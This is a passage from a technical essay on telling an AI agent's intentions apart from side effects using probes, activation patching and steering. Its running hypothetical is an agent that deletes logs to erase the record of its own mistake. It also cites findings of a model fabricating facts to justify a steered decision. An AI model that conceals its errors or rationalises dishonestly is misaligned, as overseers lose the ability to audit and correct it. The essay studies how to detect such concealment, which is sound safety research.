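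The two edits can lead to different choices when the agent has another way to erase the record. Suppose it could delete the cache and also remove the one line that records its mistake, with the extra work bringing the total penalty to 3.5. This option scores 10 + 3 − 3.5 = 9.5. If the experimenter removes only the prediction that deleting the logs will erase the record, deleting the logs scores 8, deleting the cache scores 9, and deleting the cache and removing the line still scores 9.5, so the agent does both. If the experimenter instead makes erasing the record worthless, the last option falls to 6.5, and the agent deletes only the cache.

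If an agent stops predicting that its action will cause an outcome and finds another way to cause it, that is better evidence of intention than if the agent just stops acting. A clumsy edit can easily make a model drop an action, but it is unlikely to make the model invent a new way of erasing one particular line. Looking for ways to make sure of an outcome is also a sign of intention that was missing when Ben pumped gas into the house.

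The prediction is usually the better target because the experimenter can compare it with the facts. The experimenter can check whether the old logs contain a record of the mistake and use the answer as a label for training a probe. No comparable fact shows how much the agent values losing the record. A direction in the activations that seems to make concealment less attractive might also make the model more honest in general or less concerned about its evaluation, and any of these effects could change the action.

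Telling a model that an outcome has become worthless has a different problem. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, outline a devaluation experiment in which an AI agent first learns by reward which responses earn which outcomes. In a separate phase, the experimenter sets one reward to zero or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless, then tests the agent without feedback. They warn that an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour alone reveals little about how it chose. A language model has also been trained on descriptions of how people behave in such tasks and may reproduce them. An internal edit avoids that problem because the prompt is the same with and without the edit, so it can't explain a difference between the two runs.

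### When an unchanged action means nothing

In all these tests, an unchanged action counts as evidence that the outcome was not a reason for it. Experiments on people show that this inference can be unreliable.

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that longer training had produced habits in the laboratory. People who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day of training cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to obtain a similar effect of training. Two of the experiments used electric shocks or loud noises that people could avoid, one used a different reward task, and two repeated the snack experiment. In one of the repeats, the three-day group had pressed 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897 times,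 but both groups cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar extent.

Two later teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of training. Most people in both of their groups had hardly changed their behaviour after eating the snack, so the teams proposed that a single day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack because they didn't have to eat it during the test and could save it for later.

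Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money. People earned equally valuable diamonds and gold bars, then learned that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. This time 71 of 107 people (66 percent) clearly adjusted their behaviour, and most of the other 36 adjusted somewhat. People with a weaker preference for the outcome that had kept its value tended to adjust less, with a correlation of 0.32. In the two earlier datasets, the change in how much people liked the snack also correlated with the change in how much they pressed for it, at 0.20 and 0.28.

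These correlations are modest and come from analyses the team had not planned in advance. The experiment also had no comparison group with snacks, so the switch from eating to an explicit instruction may itself have made people more deliberate. Even so, the results make it hard to accept that most people in the earlier studies were acting out of habit, and at least some of them were pressing for something they still wanted.

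The earlier teams had checked that their procedure worked, and on average people did like the snack less after eating it. But an average can fall a lot even when many individuals barely change. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also found that the analysis had classified some people in their own data as insensitive to the devaluation, even though they never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test. These people had pressed so rarely during training that stopping completely counted as a small change.

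Molinero and colleagues hoped that contingency degradation would reveal habits where devaluation had not. They ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 254 people, in which one cue received several times as much training as another. In the first experiment, people pressed in about 90 percent of the available one-second windows during training. Once pressing had become counterproductive, the rate fell to 38 percent for the heavily trained cue and 36 percent for the other. Extra training didn't make people significantly more persistent in any of the experiments.

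Some people did keep pressing, and they tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing produced coins. Given that belief, pressing was a sensible way to try to get coins. The experimenters had changed the real probabilities but not these people's expectations, just as an edit to a model's activations can leave its prediction unchanged.

A habit may also exist without showing up in behavior. Molinero and colleagues point out that people can hold back a habitual response if they have enough time, and that other researchers have found effects of extra training when people had about half a second or less to respond. A language model that reasons at length before acting might similarly override a learned tendency, but this would need testing.

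An intervention can also work and still be too weak. Molinero and colleagues criticise earlier studies that reduced ΔP but kept it above zero and treated continued pressing as a sign of habit. If pressing has no downside, it remains the best policy as long as it makes the reward even slightly more likely. The agent in case A likewise keeps deleting the logs after an edit that only halves its expectation.

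An experimenter who edits the log agent's prediction and sees no change therefore needs a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the agent still expects the record to disappear. The check has to show how far the prediction moved in each run, because an average over a hundred runs can hide the thirty in which the edit failed. Animal researchers have a convenient check, which is to test the animals again with rewards. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* reports that one of three groups of rats didn't press significantly less after the nausea treatment when the lever delivered nothing. A later test with rewards confirmed that the treatment had worked.

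The measure of behaviour also needs to be sensitive enough to detect the edit's effect. If the experimenter records only which command the agent issues, an edit that raises the probability of deleting the cache from 0.1 percent to 20 percent will usually appear to have no effect. Recording the probability of each command avoids this problem.

### Separating outcomes that occur together

Even a successful edit may change the prediction of the wrong outcome if two outcomes nearly always occur together. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by trial and error on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach the coin and appeared to want it. When the experimenters put the coin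 elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found the same thing.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often, so counting collected coins isn't enough. The later paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for the baseline. Nearly all of its apparent success therefore came from passing the coin on the way elsewhere. An auditor who counts how often the log agent's deletions destroy records of its mistakes also needs to know how often an agent with no interest in those records would destroy them.

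Moving the coin still left more than one explanation, because during training the end of the level was the furthest point to the right and also had a wall. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. An agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The network's value estimates suggested a different goal. They came from a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the learning of the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. A researcher who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall, but the agent's actions carried it past. An experimenter looking for a predicted consequence could make the same mistake, because a network can contain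 an evaluation of an outcome that its actions don't follow.

Running through the wall also doesn't prove that the agent intended to get as far right as possible. It may have learned to press "right" in any level that looks like CoinRun, without predicting where this would take it. Moving objects shows which features of the scene the behaviour depends on, but to distinguish a goal from a habit, researchers have to change what the agent predicts will happen.

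Training on more varied levels can prevent the confusion. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the error by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels. A similar remedy was less effective in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The agent stopped using the top right corner as a guide only when training placed the cheese across quite a large region around that corner. Retraining produces a different agent from the one under investigation, so an auditor can't use this remedy and has to separate the outcomes in the test itself.

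Associations from training text can draw a language model towards an object for reasons unrelated to the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b moved through a grid, written out as text, to a goal square. In one version a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the experimenters removed the door, the key no longer had a use, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards it.

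The 75 percent figure describes a small number of mistakes, because about 97 percent of the model's moves were optimal. Some of those mistakes would have been towards the key by chance. Another version of the grid, with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, better shows how much the key attracted the model. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical grid without the key (71.4 percent compared with 75.5 percent). The most informative comparison would be how often the model crossed the same square when there was no key.

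Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of their role in games, and that this association competes with the instructions. This could happen in at least two ways. The model may predict that the key will be useful later, in which case picking it up is an intended means to the goal. Or the sight of a key may trigger a move towards it without any such prediction. Removing the prediction that the key will open something should stop the detours in the first case and leave them unchanged in the second. The team's preliminary patching experiments altered the position of the agent or the goal, so they don't distinguish between the two cases.

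In the log case, an experimenter can build episodes that separate the effects of the deletion. Besides adding a backup or recording the mistake without the word "error", the experimenter can write logs whose error lines are unrelated to the agent, or make the old logs so small that deleting them removes the record but frees almost no space. Even before anyone edits the activations, these episodes provide examples in which the predictions should differ.

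Sometimes the model may not separate two outcomes. An agent that has only seen coins at the end of a level has had little reason to predict "I will get the coin" and "I will reach the end" separately. If one internal quantity represents both outcomes, every edit to it changes both predictions, and a resulting change in action is consistent with the agent intending either outcome. Clearer labels don't help, because the network has no separate predictions for them to refer to. Moving the coin would show what the agent does once the outcomes differ, but not which one it was pursuing while they coincided.

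An experimenter can check for this problem by training a separate probe for each prediction on episodes where the outcomes differ. If editing one prediction always changes the other, the test can support a conclusion only about the pair. In the log case, the experimenter could then say at most that the agent deleted the logs to get rid of "the old logs and what they contained".

### A design for the log case

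Schulz and Scheuber recommend writing down what each rival explanation predicts before running an experiment, and including at least one intervention for which the predictions differ. They apply this to an agent that keeps working for an outcome after the outcome has become worthless. One explanation is that the agent has a poor internal record of which response earns which outcome. Another is that an overly strong habit overrides what the agent knows. Switching off the pathway from cue to response should restore normal behaviour only if the habit is the cause.

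The table below applies the same approach to four explanations of the log deletion: the agent wants to erase its record (case A), wants to remove error lines so that the restart script will run, wants only free space (case B), or deletes logs out of habit. The agent can delete the logs, the cache or both. Each prediction in the table assumes that the edit passed its manipulation check and was large enough to matter.

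The edit to the predicted free space shows whether any consequence affects the choice. If the agent in case A expects the logs to free no space, deleting only the logs scores 3 − 2 = 1 and deleting only the cache scores 9. Deleting both scores 10 + 3 − 3 = 10, so the agent deletes both. An agent that only wants space deletes the cache, and only the habitual agent still deletes just the logs. The last row is a control, an equally large edit to a prediction that should not affect any agent's choice. If the action changes there, the editing method is disturbing the model.

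The options must also be similar enough in other respects for the suspected motive to determine the agent's choice. If the logs are much easier to delete than the cache, an agent that wants the record gone might have deleted them anyway, and then no test for concealment will detect its motive. The experimenter should therefore use episodes in which the agent chooses the logs even though the cache is slightly easier to delete.

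| Edit to what the agent expects or values | Wants to erase its record | Wants to remove error lines | Wants only free space | Deletes logs out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | Logs | Logs | Logs | Logs |
| Deleting the logs will not erase the record | Cache, perhaps with another attempt to erase the record | Logs | Logs | Logs |
| Deleting the cache will also erase the record | Cache | Logs | Logs | Logs |
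| Erasing the record is worth nothing | Cache, with no other attempt to erase the record | Logs | Logs | Logs |
| Deleting the logs will not remove the error lines | Logs | Another attempt to remove the error lines | Logs | Logs |
| Deleting the logs will free no space | Both | Both | Cache | Logs |
| Deleting the logs will not change the folder's date (control) | Logs | Logs | Logs | Logs |

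## Finding the model's prediction before it acts

All of these edits assume that the experimenter has found the activations that carry the agent's expectation about the record. The usual way to find them is to train a probe, but a probe can score well by reading something else. A representation has to meet three requirements to count as the relevant prediction:

- It carries information about the outcome and not just the topic. "Deleting the logs will erase the record" is different from "these logs mention a mistake".
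- It differs between the available actions, including the one the agent doesn't take. An agent that deletes the logs in order to erase the record must expect the record to survive if it deletes the cache.
- It is present before the agent settles on an action, because a later prediction can't have influenced the choice.

### Outcome or topic?

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examines probes that detect harmful requests from a model's activations. Several types of classifier reached 99 percent accuracy on data like their training data, but only about 23 to 30 percent on cleaned datasets, because they had learned superficial patterns. A probe for the log case could fail the same way. If most of the episodes in which the record disappears come from incident reports, and most of the others come from routine maintenance, the probe may learn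 to recognise incident reports.

Researchers can separate the outcome from everything that normally accompanies it by varying the two independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. Tests tend to use rigid formats such as multiple choice, while real users write casually, so the study varies context and format separately, including by rewriting real users' requests as benchmark questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that standard probes mainly tracked the format, but probes trained on paired examples recovered a signal of the context itself.

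In the log case, one prompt could state that the nightly backup covers the old logs but not the cache, and the other that it covers the cache but not the old logs. The two prompts share the same words and topic. If the logs hold the only original record, deleting them erases it permanently under the second prompt but not the first.

The experimenter should also train a baseline classifier on the raw text of the prompt, to check whether the text alone gives away the state the probe is meant to find. In Sion's experiment, Gemma-4-31B-it read a description of a small graph in which two actions led down separate branches, and chose one. The probe had to identify a state on the branch the model had rejected. Sion originally planned to use the last state on that branch, but an audit of 300 pilot examples showed that it always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could have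 found it without following any path. Sion therefore switched to a state halfway along the branch. The probe identified this state in both versions of a graph in only 2 percent of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice did so in 19.5 percent.

A text baseline shows whether a shallow cue in the prompt is enough to work out the answer. If it is, a good probe score is only weak evidence about what the model has computed. The baseline can't show that the activations contain information missing from the prompt, because the prompt and the model's weights determine the activations. A sufficiently elaborate program could always work out the answer from the text.

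A poor score can also be misleading. Sion later found that the probe couldn't reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, so its failure on the rejected branch was weak evidence about the model. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) checked their probe by adding an artificial signal for the correct answer to the activations. The probe found the answer 97.5 percent of the time with the signal at full strength and 31.7 percent of the time at a tenth of that strength, compared with about 19 percent for guessing. The probe could therefore detect that signal, but the model might encode the same information differently.

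Finally, the probe needs testing on kinds of scenarios that are missing from its training data. Holding back random episodes isn't enough if near-copies of them remain in the training set. For example, a probe trained on scenarios involving logs and caches could be tested on an agent that deletes old emails or database tables, some of which contain the only record of a mistake. If the probe still works, it is more likely to be detecting the loss of a record than some feature of log directories. Failure would be harder to interpret. In *Why2Speak*, a probe trained on short reconstructed conversations scored near chance on full ones, even though probes trained separately on each kind found broadly the same pattern.

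### Outcome or decision?

Even a probe that does not respond to the topic may be detecting the agent's decision rather than its prediction of the outcome. Suppose an experimenter labels 1,000 episodes by whether the record was gone at the end. The record was always in the logs. The agent deleted the logs in 500 episodes and the cache in the other 500, but the record survived 50 of the log deletions because a backup existed. A probe that detects only whether the agent will delete the logs is wrong in those 50 episodes and right in the other 950. It scores 95 percent as a probe for "the record will be erased" without carrying any information about the record.

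To distinguish the model's prediction of an outcome from its choice of action, the experimenter keeps the action the same and changes the outcome. For example, the experimenter compares episodes in which the agent deletes logs that have a backup with episodes in which it deletes logs that don't. It also helps to change the action and keep the outcome the same, by including episodes in which the record is in the cache, so that deleting the cache erases it.

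| Episode | What happens to the record | Probe that reads the outcome | Probe that reads "the logs will be deleted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the logs, no backup | Erased | Erased | Erased |
| Agent deletes the logs, backup exists | Survives | Survives | Erased |
| Agent deletes the cache, which holds the only record | Erased | Erased | Survives |
| Agent deletes the cache, record is in the logs | Survives | Survives | Survives |

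The accuracy of the probe that reads the decision falls to 50 percent when there are equal numbers of all four kinds of episode. To get all four kinds, the experimenter has to make the agent choose each option in some episodes, for example by changing how long each directory would take to rebuild. Those changes must be independent of where the record is, or the rebuilding time becomes another cue.

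Models sometimes provide such examples without prompting, because what they represent can differ from what they do. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. Four models either called an unnecessary tool or failed to call a necessary one on 26.5 to 54 percent of arithmetic questions. The team could therefore train separate probes for "a tool is needed" and "the model will call a tool". The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles in the late layers, at the last token before the response.

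An experimenter can make the same comparison between "the record will be erased" and "the logs will be deleted". If the two directions are nearly the same, adding one to the activations will also add most of the other, and the edit will change the decision directly. Using nearly perpendicular directions avoids that problem at the edited layer, but later layers may still combine them.

### The action not taken

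So far the label has been what happened to the record, which depends on what the agent did. But an agent that compares its options before choosing needs two predictions, one for deleting the logs and one for deleting the cache. The experimenter has to look for both, whichever option the agent chooses. Labels are easiest to get where fixed rules determine the result of each move, as in chess or Sokoban.

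Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, trained probes on three language models to read the value of every available move in a grid world. They defined a move's value by how far the agent would then be from the goal, given the obstacles it had seen. The probes ranked moves correctly even when the agent needed a detour, where a baseline that used distance alone failed. In 34 to 58 percent of positions, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one. In less than 2 percent, the model chose the best move and the probe ranked a worse one first. A probe that only read the model's choice would have made the same mistakes as the model, so these probes were reading something else.

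That something was how good each move was overall, which isn't enough for a test of intention. Deleting the logs could have a high value because it frees space, takes little effort or erases the record. The experimenter needs a probe that detects only the prediction that the record will be erased.

A probe may also appear to find a prediction about the rejected action when it is working by elimination. In Sion's graphs, only two states were two steps from the start, one on each branch. A control that identified the state on the chosen branch and then picked the other one was right in 81.8 percent of pairs, compared with 68.8 percent for the best probe aimed directly at the rejected branch. The log case has the same problem if the record is always in exactly one of the two directories, because the effect of deleting the logs on the record then determines the effect of deleting the cache.

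Let r(logs) and r(cache) equal 1 if the corresponding deletion would leave no record and 0 otherwise. The experimenter needs episodes with all four combinations:

- (1, 0): the only record is in the logs.
- (0, 1): the only record is in the cache.
- (1, 1): a scheduled job will wipe the record whatever the agent does.
- (0, 0): a backup will preserve the record whatever the agent does.

If all four are equally common, knowing one value gives no information about the other.

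Sion fixed the graph task in a similar way, by giving the rejected branch two continuations, one leading to a reward and one to a dead end. Each graph had a partner in which the two continuations swapped roles. The model's choice and the activations at the names of the two candidates were identical in both graphs, so a decoder that used only these would give the same answer for both and be right at most half the time. The probe also used the activation just before the model's answer, but it was right only 52.1 percent of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. The probe had passed its sensitivity checks, including one in which it identified the continuation of the chosen branch 75.6 percent of the time.

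The model may have computed only what it needed to make the choice, or it may have stored the rest elsewhere. When the swapped lines came early enough in the prompt to affect the activations at the candidates' names, accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 70.3 percent. A prediction about the cache may likewise be easier to find at the words that name the cache than at the last token before the command. Luo and colleagues used this approach in a simulated online shop, averaging the activations at each mention of a product.

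### Decisions made before any written reasoning

The remaining requirement is that the prediction form before the agent decides. If the agent decides before it writes anything, a prediction that forms during its written reasoning comes too late to explain the choice.

Esakkiraja and colleagues found strong signs of this with probes trained on tool-calling decisions. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first word of reasoning, the probability that a probe ranked a random example with a tool call above a random example without one exceeded 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations and 0.90 in the fourth. This probability dropped early in the reasoning and rose to almost 1 by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its final one in more than 80 percent of cases, so the decision seems to have changed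 during the reasoning in a minority of cases.

Some of that early signal may come from the prompt. When2Call includes requests with an empty tool list, and a classifier that saw only the text could get those right. The probe results don't include a text-only baseline.

The steering experiments, which reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, are better evidence that the signal affects the model's decisions. Steering GLM-Z1-9B towards a tool call on BFCL had the largest effect, while steering it away from one on When2Call never reversed more than 11 percent of decisions. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first. The strongest steering towards a tool call on When2Call reversed 62 percent of its decisions with reasoning and 29 percent without.

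That difference would be surprising if the model had fully decided before reasoning. But the team steered the model while it wrote as well as while it read the prompt, so longer reasoning also gave the steering more chances to work. The experiment shows that the direction influences the decision, but not that the decision was final before the reasoning began.

The team had two language models compare the written reasoning with and without steering, to see how it rationalised these reversals. The two models agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call on When2Call had succeeded. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented facts, default settings or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it mentioned a reason against the call and dismissed it. A decision can therefore produce claims about the world that look like reasons for it. An agent that has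 already decided to delete the logs might similarly write that nobody needs them.

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is another version of their study of questions with two answers. It reports similar results for three Qwen 2.5 and two Gemma 2 models. Steering reversed more than half of the answers. Random pushes of the same size had less effect, but in the smaller models they could still reverse close to half, as you would expect if the push left the model guessing. The steered models sometimes stated correct facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, which suggests the answer didn't depend on the written argument. In a separate test on a reasoning model, the probes predicted the answer with some success, but steering rarely changed it.

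Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts such as "implausible", which then determine the answer, rather than the answer itself ("my answer is A"). This makes it harder to tell when the model decides. If an agent deletes logs because it expects the record to disappear, a probe trained to predict the deletion may detect that expectation instead of the decision. The experimenter would then think the agent had already decided, and wrongly conclude that the expectation came too late to be the reason. The decision probe therefore needs the same balanced episodes as the outcome probe.

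In *Why2Speak*, by contrast, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B seems to have formed its decision late. Before the model began to reason, the probe scored 0.664 and the text baseline 0.631. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe still scored no higher than 0.68. A prediction made halfway through could therefore have affected the choice. These results come from 196 examples and four points in the reasoning, though, and on longer conversations the activations contained a modest early signal.

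### When is the choice settled?

The experimenter can train separate probes for the outcome and the decision at successive positions: the end of the prompt, several points in the reasoning, and the last token before the command. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly tracks how an agent's preferences among actions develop. The experimenter should compare each probe with a baseline that uses all the text up to the same position, including what the model has written. Otherwise, once the model has written "this will remove the record", the probe may beat the baseline just by recovering that sentence.

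A probe meant to detect a model's decision can also pick up the word the model is about to write instead. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles in which it discussed several candidate answers before picking one. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6 percent of the time. A probe for the final answer at the same position was right only 22.1 percent of the time, close to chance. In an exploratory experiment, the team replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model named the new candidate next in 70 percent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent. A probe may therefore indicate that an agent has decided to clear the cache when it is only about to write "I could clear the cache."

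Han and colleagues got a different result when they tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with another type of probe. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention, and it was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. They couldn't determine which difference between the two experiments was responsible.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing a probe's output with the answer the model currently favours, and checking whether that preference lasts. In its experiments, the model usually settled on the correct answer only near the end of its reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that a probe can reliably detect when a model commits to an answer during its reasoning.

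For the log case, the experimenter could let the agent continue 50 times from each position and count how often it deletes the logs. If it deletes them in 25 continuations from one position and 49 from the next, the choice was mostly settled between the two. The agent should be free to finish its reasoning each time, because forcing an immediate answer can alter the choice. *Why2Speak* found that cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, and that replacing the missing part with meaningless filler changed even more.

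If the agent nearly always deletes the logs even when it restarts from the end of the prompt, the experimenter has to look for the prediction earlier, while the agent is still reading the prompt. During that stage, a transformer's activations at layer 10 depend only on lower layers, at the same token and earlier ones, so a decision that first arises at layer 20 can't have produced a prediction at layer 10. This no longer holds once the model starts writing, because each new token enters at the bottom layer and can carry the decision with it. Even while the model reads the prompt, a decision may already exist at layer 10 in a form that the probe misses.

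Looking before the model reasons may also make some predictions easier to find. In the grid world that Arghal and colleagues studied, probes predicted the model's next move most accurately after it had reasoned, at 66.5 percent. But for sequences of five or more moves, the best probe used activations from before the reasoning. It got all five moves right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing.

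A prediction that appears only after the agent has chosen may result from that choice, because the agent may work out what the deletion will do while writing its command. A probe could then detect "the record will be erased" with near-perfect accuracy, even though the prediction played no part in the choice.

Testing only such a late prediction can also wrongly clear an agent that wanted the record gone. If the agent predicted the erasure while reading the prompt and chose the logs for that reason, editing a later copy of the prediction would not change the action.

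## Changing the prediction by patching or steering

Once a probe has found where the agent represents its prediction that the record will disappear, an experimenter can change that representation by patching or steering. Patching replaces activations with ones from another episode, while steering shifts the existing activations in a chosen direction. Neither method changes the prompt.

### Patching step by step

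Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the general procedure. In the log case it has five steps:

1. Write two episodes that differ in one fact about the outcome. In the recipient, the nightly backup covers the cache but not the old logs, so deleting the logs erases the record. In the donor, the backup covers the logs but not the cache, so the record survives. Both prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up.
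2. Run the model on the donor and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the recipient and note how strongly it prefers deleting the logs to deleting the cache.
4. Run the recipient again, but overwrite the activations at a chosen layer and position with the donor's. Let the rest of the network continue as usual and measure the preference again.
5. Repeat this for other layers, positions and pairs of episodes.

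The direction of the change matters, as it did in cases A and C. If the patch makes the deletion less likely, that suggests the agent wanted the erasure. If it makes the deletion more likely, the agent was probably putting up with the erasure.

The donor should be a realistic prompt. Some earlier studies created the second run by adding random noise to the input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this with replacing a key phrase with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The two methods pointed to different parts of the network. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the largest patching effect was two to five times higher with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend replacing phrases.

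The best places to patch or steer first are the layers and positions where a probe could read the prediction before the agent settled on an action. If intervening there changes nothing, *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, concludes that the relevant information was elsewhere. Another possible explanation is that the model doesn't use the prediction.

### The transfer score

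The usual measure of the result is the share of the gap between recipient and donor that the patch closes:

transfer score = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Each term is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of deleting the logs to the probability of deleting the cache. A command usually has several tokens, so its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means the recipient behaves like the donor.

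Suppose the agent always deletes one of the two directories. It deletes the logs with probability 80 percent in the recipient run, 30 percent in the donor run and 40 percent after patching. The log-odds are 1.39, −0.85 and −0.41, so the score is (−0.41 − 1.39) / (−0.85 − 1.39), or about 0.80.

Plain probabilities happen to give the same score here, but they can hide large effects when the agent is nearly certain. If the probability is 99.9 percent in the recipient, 50 percent in the donor and 99 percent after patching, the patch closes 2 percent of the gap in probability but 33 percent of the gap in log-odds. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer log-odds because components of a transformer mostly add to them, whereas the same addition can change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

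A patch can also score well by damaging the model. In the first example, an edit that left the agent choosing at random would bring the log-odds to 0 and score 0.62. The experimenter should also check each command's probability separately and try donors unrelated to the backup. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) ignored any change of answer if the two possible answers had a combined probability below 30 percent. With that rule, activations from an unrelated prompt changed the answer about 4 percent of the time, and random numbers about 2 percent.

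### When the donor's decision comes along

The donor in the log case usually deletes the cache. If the patch copies the decision to delete the cache along with the prediction that the record will survive, the recipient may delete the cache because of the copied decision. The score would then be high even if the sentence about the backup had triggered the choice through a learned association, without any prediction about the record.

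In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) show that an ordinary patch can be badly misleading. They trained small language models in which one module has information about who holds each object and another has information about where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the first module can send the holder's name for the second to look up, or it can work out the location itself and send that. Two of the models had the same architecture but different training data, and an ordinary patch changed both models' answers to the donor's every time.

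He and Wu then chose donors for which each possible explanation predicts a different answer. In the recipient run, Jeff is in the room with the ball, and Bill is at the hospital. In the donor run, Bill is in the kitchen with the ball. After the patch, a model that does not use the message outputs "room", one that passes on the donor's answer outputs "kitchen", and one that looks up Bill in its own memory outputs "hospital". One of the two models gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other gave the looked-up answer in all 512. The method also classified every case correctly in four networks that He and Wu had built to work in a known way.

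The log case needs donors in which the prediction and the action vary independently. The experimenter can get them by changing the penalty for each deletion. For example, the agent from case A values losing the record at 3. If the logs have a backup and the penalty for deleting the cache rises from 1 to 4, deleting the logs scores 8 and deleting the cache scores 6, so this donor deletes the logs while expecting the record to survive. If the logs have no backup and the penalty for deleting them rises from 2 to 6, deleting the logs scores 7 and deleting the cache scores 9, so this donor deletes the cache while expecting that deleting the logs would erase the record.

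| Donor | Expected result of deleting the logs | Donor deletes | Recipient's choice if the patch carries only the prediction | Recipient's choice if the patch carries only the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs backed up | Record survives | Cache | Cache | Cache |
| Logs backed up, cache slow to rebuild | Record survives | Logs | Cache | Logs |
| Logs not backed up, slow to delete | Record erased | Cache | Logs | Cache |
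| Logs not backed up, prompt reworded | Record erased | Logs | Logs | Logs |

The donor with the slow cache is the most useful. If the recipient switches to the cache, it can't have copied the donor's decision, because neither run chose the cache on its own. The patch might also carry the information that the cache is slow to rebuild, but that would push the recipient towards the logs. The donor with the slow logs gives a less clear result, because a switch to the cache could come from the donor's decision or from its information about the logs.

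The transfer score doesn't work for the slow-cache donor because donor and recipient both prefer the logs, so the denominator is close to zero. The experimenter can instead report the raw change in log-odds, or divide it by the gap for the ordinary donor in the first row.

Thavarasa and Sukumar used the same kind of design to find where a decision enters the activations. They gave three models the rule that a number above 5 means "dog" and any other number means "cat". The recipient prompt had a number above 5, so its answer was "dog". One donor prompt had the opposite rule and a low number, so the condition "above 5" was false but the answer was still "dog". When they copied the last token's activations at layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, the recipient nearly always answered "cat", because it applied its own rule to the donor's false condition. At layer 23, the same donor had no effect, while a donor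 with a true condition and the answer "cat" changed the recipient's answer 99 percent of the time. The patch therefore carried the condition at layer 22 and the answer at layer 23. Layers carrying only the condition met the team's strict criterion in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language.

Another remedy is to use a donor prompt that doesn't call for a decision. It describes the logs, the backup and the fate of the record, but doesn't ask the agent to free any space. The experimenter can get the same result by putting the request at the end of both prompts and patching only the words before it. The model reads from left to right, so its activations at those words can't depend on the request, though it may still guess the request if the text mentions a full disk. A patch from such a donor may also fail for an uninteresting reason, because a model may not work out what a deletion would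 do until it has to consider one.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where models often answer "walk" and overlook that the car has to be there. They copied the last token's activations from a donor prompt that stated the overlooked fact but still asked for the choice. In Qwen3-14B, this patch moved the log-odds by 6.4 towards the right answer, which multiplies the odds by about 600. They also patched versions of the questions in which the constraint didn't apply. If the patch had copied a decision, it should have moved those answers too, but their log-odds changed by only −0.84. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe detected with 88 percent accuracy whether the constraint applied, yet the patch changed the log-odds by just −0.07.

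### Steering step by step

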